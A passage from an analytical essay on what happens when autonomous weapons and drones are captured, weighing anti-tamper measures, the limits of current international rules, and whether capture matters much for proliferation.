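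In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures it. Only the key, which is easy to change, should have to stay secret. Applied to weapons, this principle would mean choosing rules that still work once the enemy has read them. A rule to attack only active radars would still work fairly well. A rule that identifies fighters by their clothes or the way they walk would fail badly, since fighters can change both as soon as they know about it.

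Capture can also help civilians if it lets investigators find out why a weapon struck them. In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had struck in the village of Velykyi Burluk after apparently detecting a cluster of vehicles by a postal depot and people at a nearby market. Long War Journal offers two explanations, if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or programmers may have listed civilian vehicles as targets because Ukrainian troops often use them. Investigators who could read a captured drone's code might be able to establish whether the cause was a technical failure or the programmers' decision.

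### Countermeasures and what they cost

Designers can try to make a lost weapon useless to whoever finds it. Each method has a cost for the army that uses it.

| Measure | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| User authorisation, so that the weapon works only for approved people | A captor using the weapon | Locks out the army's own soldiers if the approved person is dead or the link is jammed |
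| Expiry, so that permission to operate lapses after a set time | Later use of lost or stolen weapons | Weapons in a besieged garrison may stop working when it needs them most |
| Erasing data | Copying the software and learning the rules | Destroys evidence, and a false alarm leaves the weapon useless |
| Self-destruction | All four gains, if it works | May injure people nearby, and a failed attempt can leave live explosives |

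The hard part is deciding how readily a weapon should disable itself. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, and 20 come down intact in enemy territory. Under a strict setting, a drone that loses contact for a few minutes shuts down for good. This disables 19 of the 20, but also 150 drones that had only been jammed. A lenient setting disables only 12 of the 20, but shuts down just ten of the others.

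In this invented example, the strict setting keeps seven more drones out of enemy hands but loses 140 missions, or 20 for each drone. That is far too many to give up if the enemy would have flown each captured drone back only once. Giving up that many might be sensible for a ground robot that could go on killing for years, or for a weapon large enough to bring down a building. The enemy can also exploit a strict setting, because jamming would then put drones out of action permanently.

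Keeping secrets is harder than preventing reuse. If erasure works on 98% of the drones that come down intact, the enemy can reuse hardly any of their software directly, but he needs only one failure to read the rules. With *n* intact drones, the chance that at least one is still readable is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

For the 24 drones a month in the earlier example, this is about 38% in the first month and 77% after three months. An army that sends thousands of identical drones should therefore expect the enemy to read the drones' rules sooner or later, and be ready to change them. Sending fewer drones would help, as would giving each one only the part of the target list it needs for its mission. An army could do both without any special electronics.

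Erasure also has a drawback for everybody except the army. If the drones in Zaporizhzhia had wiped their computers, Ukrainian investigators might never have learned what kinds of object the drones were looking for. Erasure stops an enemy from exploiting lawful rules, but it would also help a government hide unlawful ones. The army could partly address this by giving cleared inspectors a copy of the rules before launch, just as inspectors might check for changes made by the owner, although an army that meant to bomb gas stations would be unlikely to cooperate.

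Rules that make weapons abort attacks can lead to more of them being captured. A missile that hits its target leaves little to study, but one that aborts its attack has to come down somewhere. In the example of the missile and the hospital, a sensible fallback was to disarm the warhead and steer for empty ground. That protects the patients but may give the enemy a nearly complete missile. Destroying the missile in the air would prevent the enemy from studying it but could drop burning fuel and fragments on the town around the hospital. A designer who takes civilian safety seriously will sometimes have to accept losing the missile to the enemy.

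Money limits the options for protecting cheap drones. If protection against tampering added 10% to the $35,000 price of a LUCAS, the same budget would buy 909 drones instead of 1,000. Generals who want large numbers of expendable weapons may decide that the protection isn't worth the money. The unencrypted computers in Zaporizhzhia suggest that Russia either made that choice or didn't consider it, although those drones were experimental.

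Vanderelst and Winfield consider another safeguard, in which a robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to deter determined hackers or designers. In their view, engineering cannot prevent misuse, and governance backed by legislation is needed. For an autonomous weapon, the check has a further drawback, since armies want autonomy largely because they expect to lose contact with the weapon.

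### What states have agreed

There is little law on the capture of autonomous weapons. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups. These are sensible things to consider, but the principle is not binding and does not call on states to do more than consider them. A government could discuss the risk of terrorists acquiring a drone, buy it without safeguards, and plausibly claim to have followed the principle.

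The draft text of December 2025 says that people should be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon in time. This is useful when a supervisor notices a mistake, but it helps much less when an enemy captures the weapon, because the owner may not know where it is or may have no way to reach it. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have ordered them to switch off. A weapon like that would have to deactivate itself.

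States have set precise standards for self-deactivation before. The same convention's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

A similar rule for autonomous weapons would improve on "consider" because inspectors could test a batch and count the failures. It would suit ground weapons best, since those could otherwise stay active for months after a ceasefire. But the mine rule is meant to protect people such as a farmer who later walks across the field, and it assumes that nobody is trying to make the mine work again. An autonomous weapon could pass the same test and still be useful to a captor with a workshop and a new battery.

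A rule about terrorists would also have to cover weapons that are stolen, sold or given away rather than lost in battle. A guard can sell a crate of drones from a depot, and a government can give drones to an allied militia. User authorisation might help with the stolen crate, but it will not stop the militia, because the government would hand over the authorisation too.

### Whether capture matters much

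Defenders of autonomous weapons have a strong reply to much of this, which is that a hostile group doesn't need to capture one. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, makes a good case for this in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*. RUSI considers the spread of these weapons inevitable and sorts them into three classes.

RUSI considers home-made weapons, which use commercial technology, the biggest proliferation risk, especially among armed groups. They are often fragile, and a single one makes little difference to a modern army, though large numbers could cause trouble. Military products that anyone with enough money can buy are slightly less likely to spread but would do more damage. "Boutique" weapons are expensive systems for particular tasks, such as attacking part of an opponent's strategic defences. RUSI thinks these would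 be the most destabilising, but that only the richest states are likely to have them for now.

The Russian drones support this view. Russia built the V2U despite sanctions, using parts such as a Chinese motor, Chinese batteries and a computer that an American company sells for civilian use. A group that can buy such parts and find someone to write the software does not need to capture an enemy drone.

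Capture is therefore probably a minor way to acquire cheap autonomous drones. It could matter more for expensive weapons built in small numbers, because a state that cannot afford to develop one might learn a lot from a single example. The state would still need the money and skill to build copies, and Iran's experience with the RQ-170 suggests that these may be much worse than the original. An armed group that found such a weapon could probably use it for one attack at most, because it could not maintain or replace it.

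The reply does not apply to learning the rules. A group that builds its own drone learns nothing about what the enemy's drones will not attack. To find out, it has to examine one of the enemy's drones, watch how they behave, or find someone who will talk. The group gains more from learning the rules when they are more detailed, so an army with an elaborate ethical governor has more to lose than an army whose drones only attack radars.

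RUSI's findings also count against the hope that building rules into weapons will make autonomous warfare more humane in general. A home-made drone has only the rules its maker chose to include, so an army that puts an excellent, tamper-proof governor in every weapon it owns can still face drones without one.
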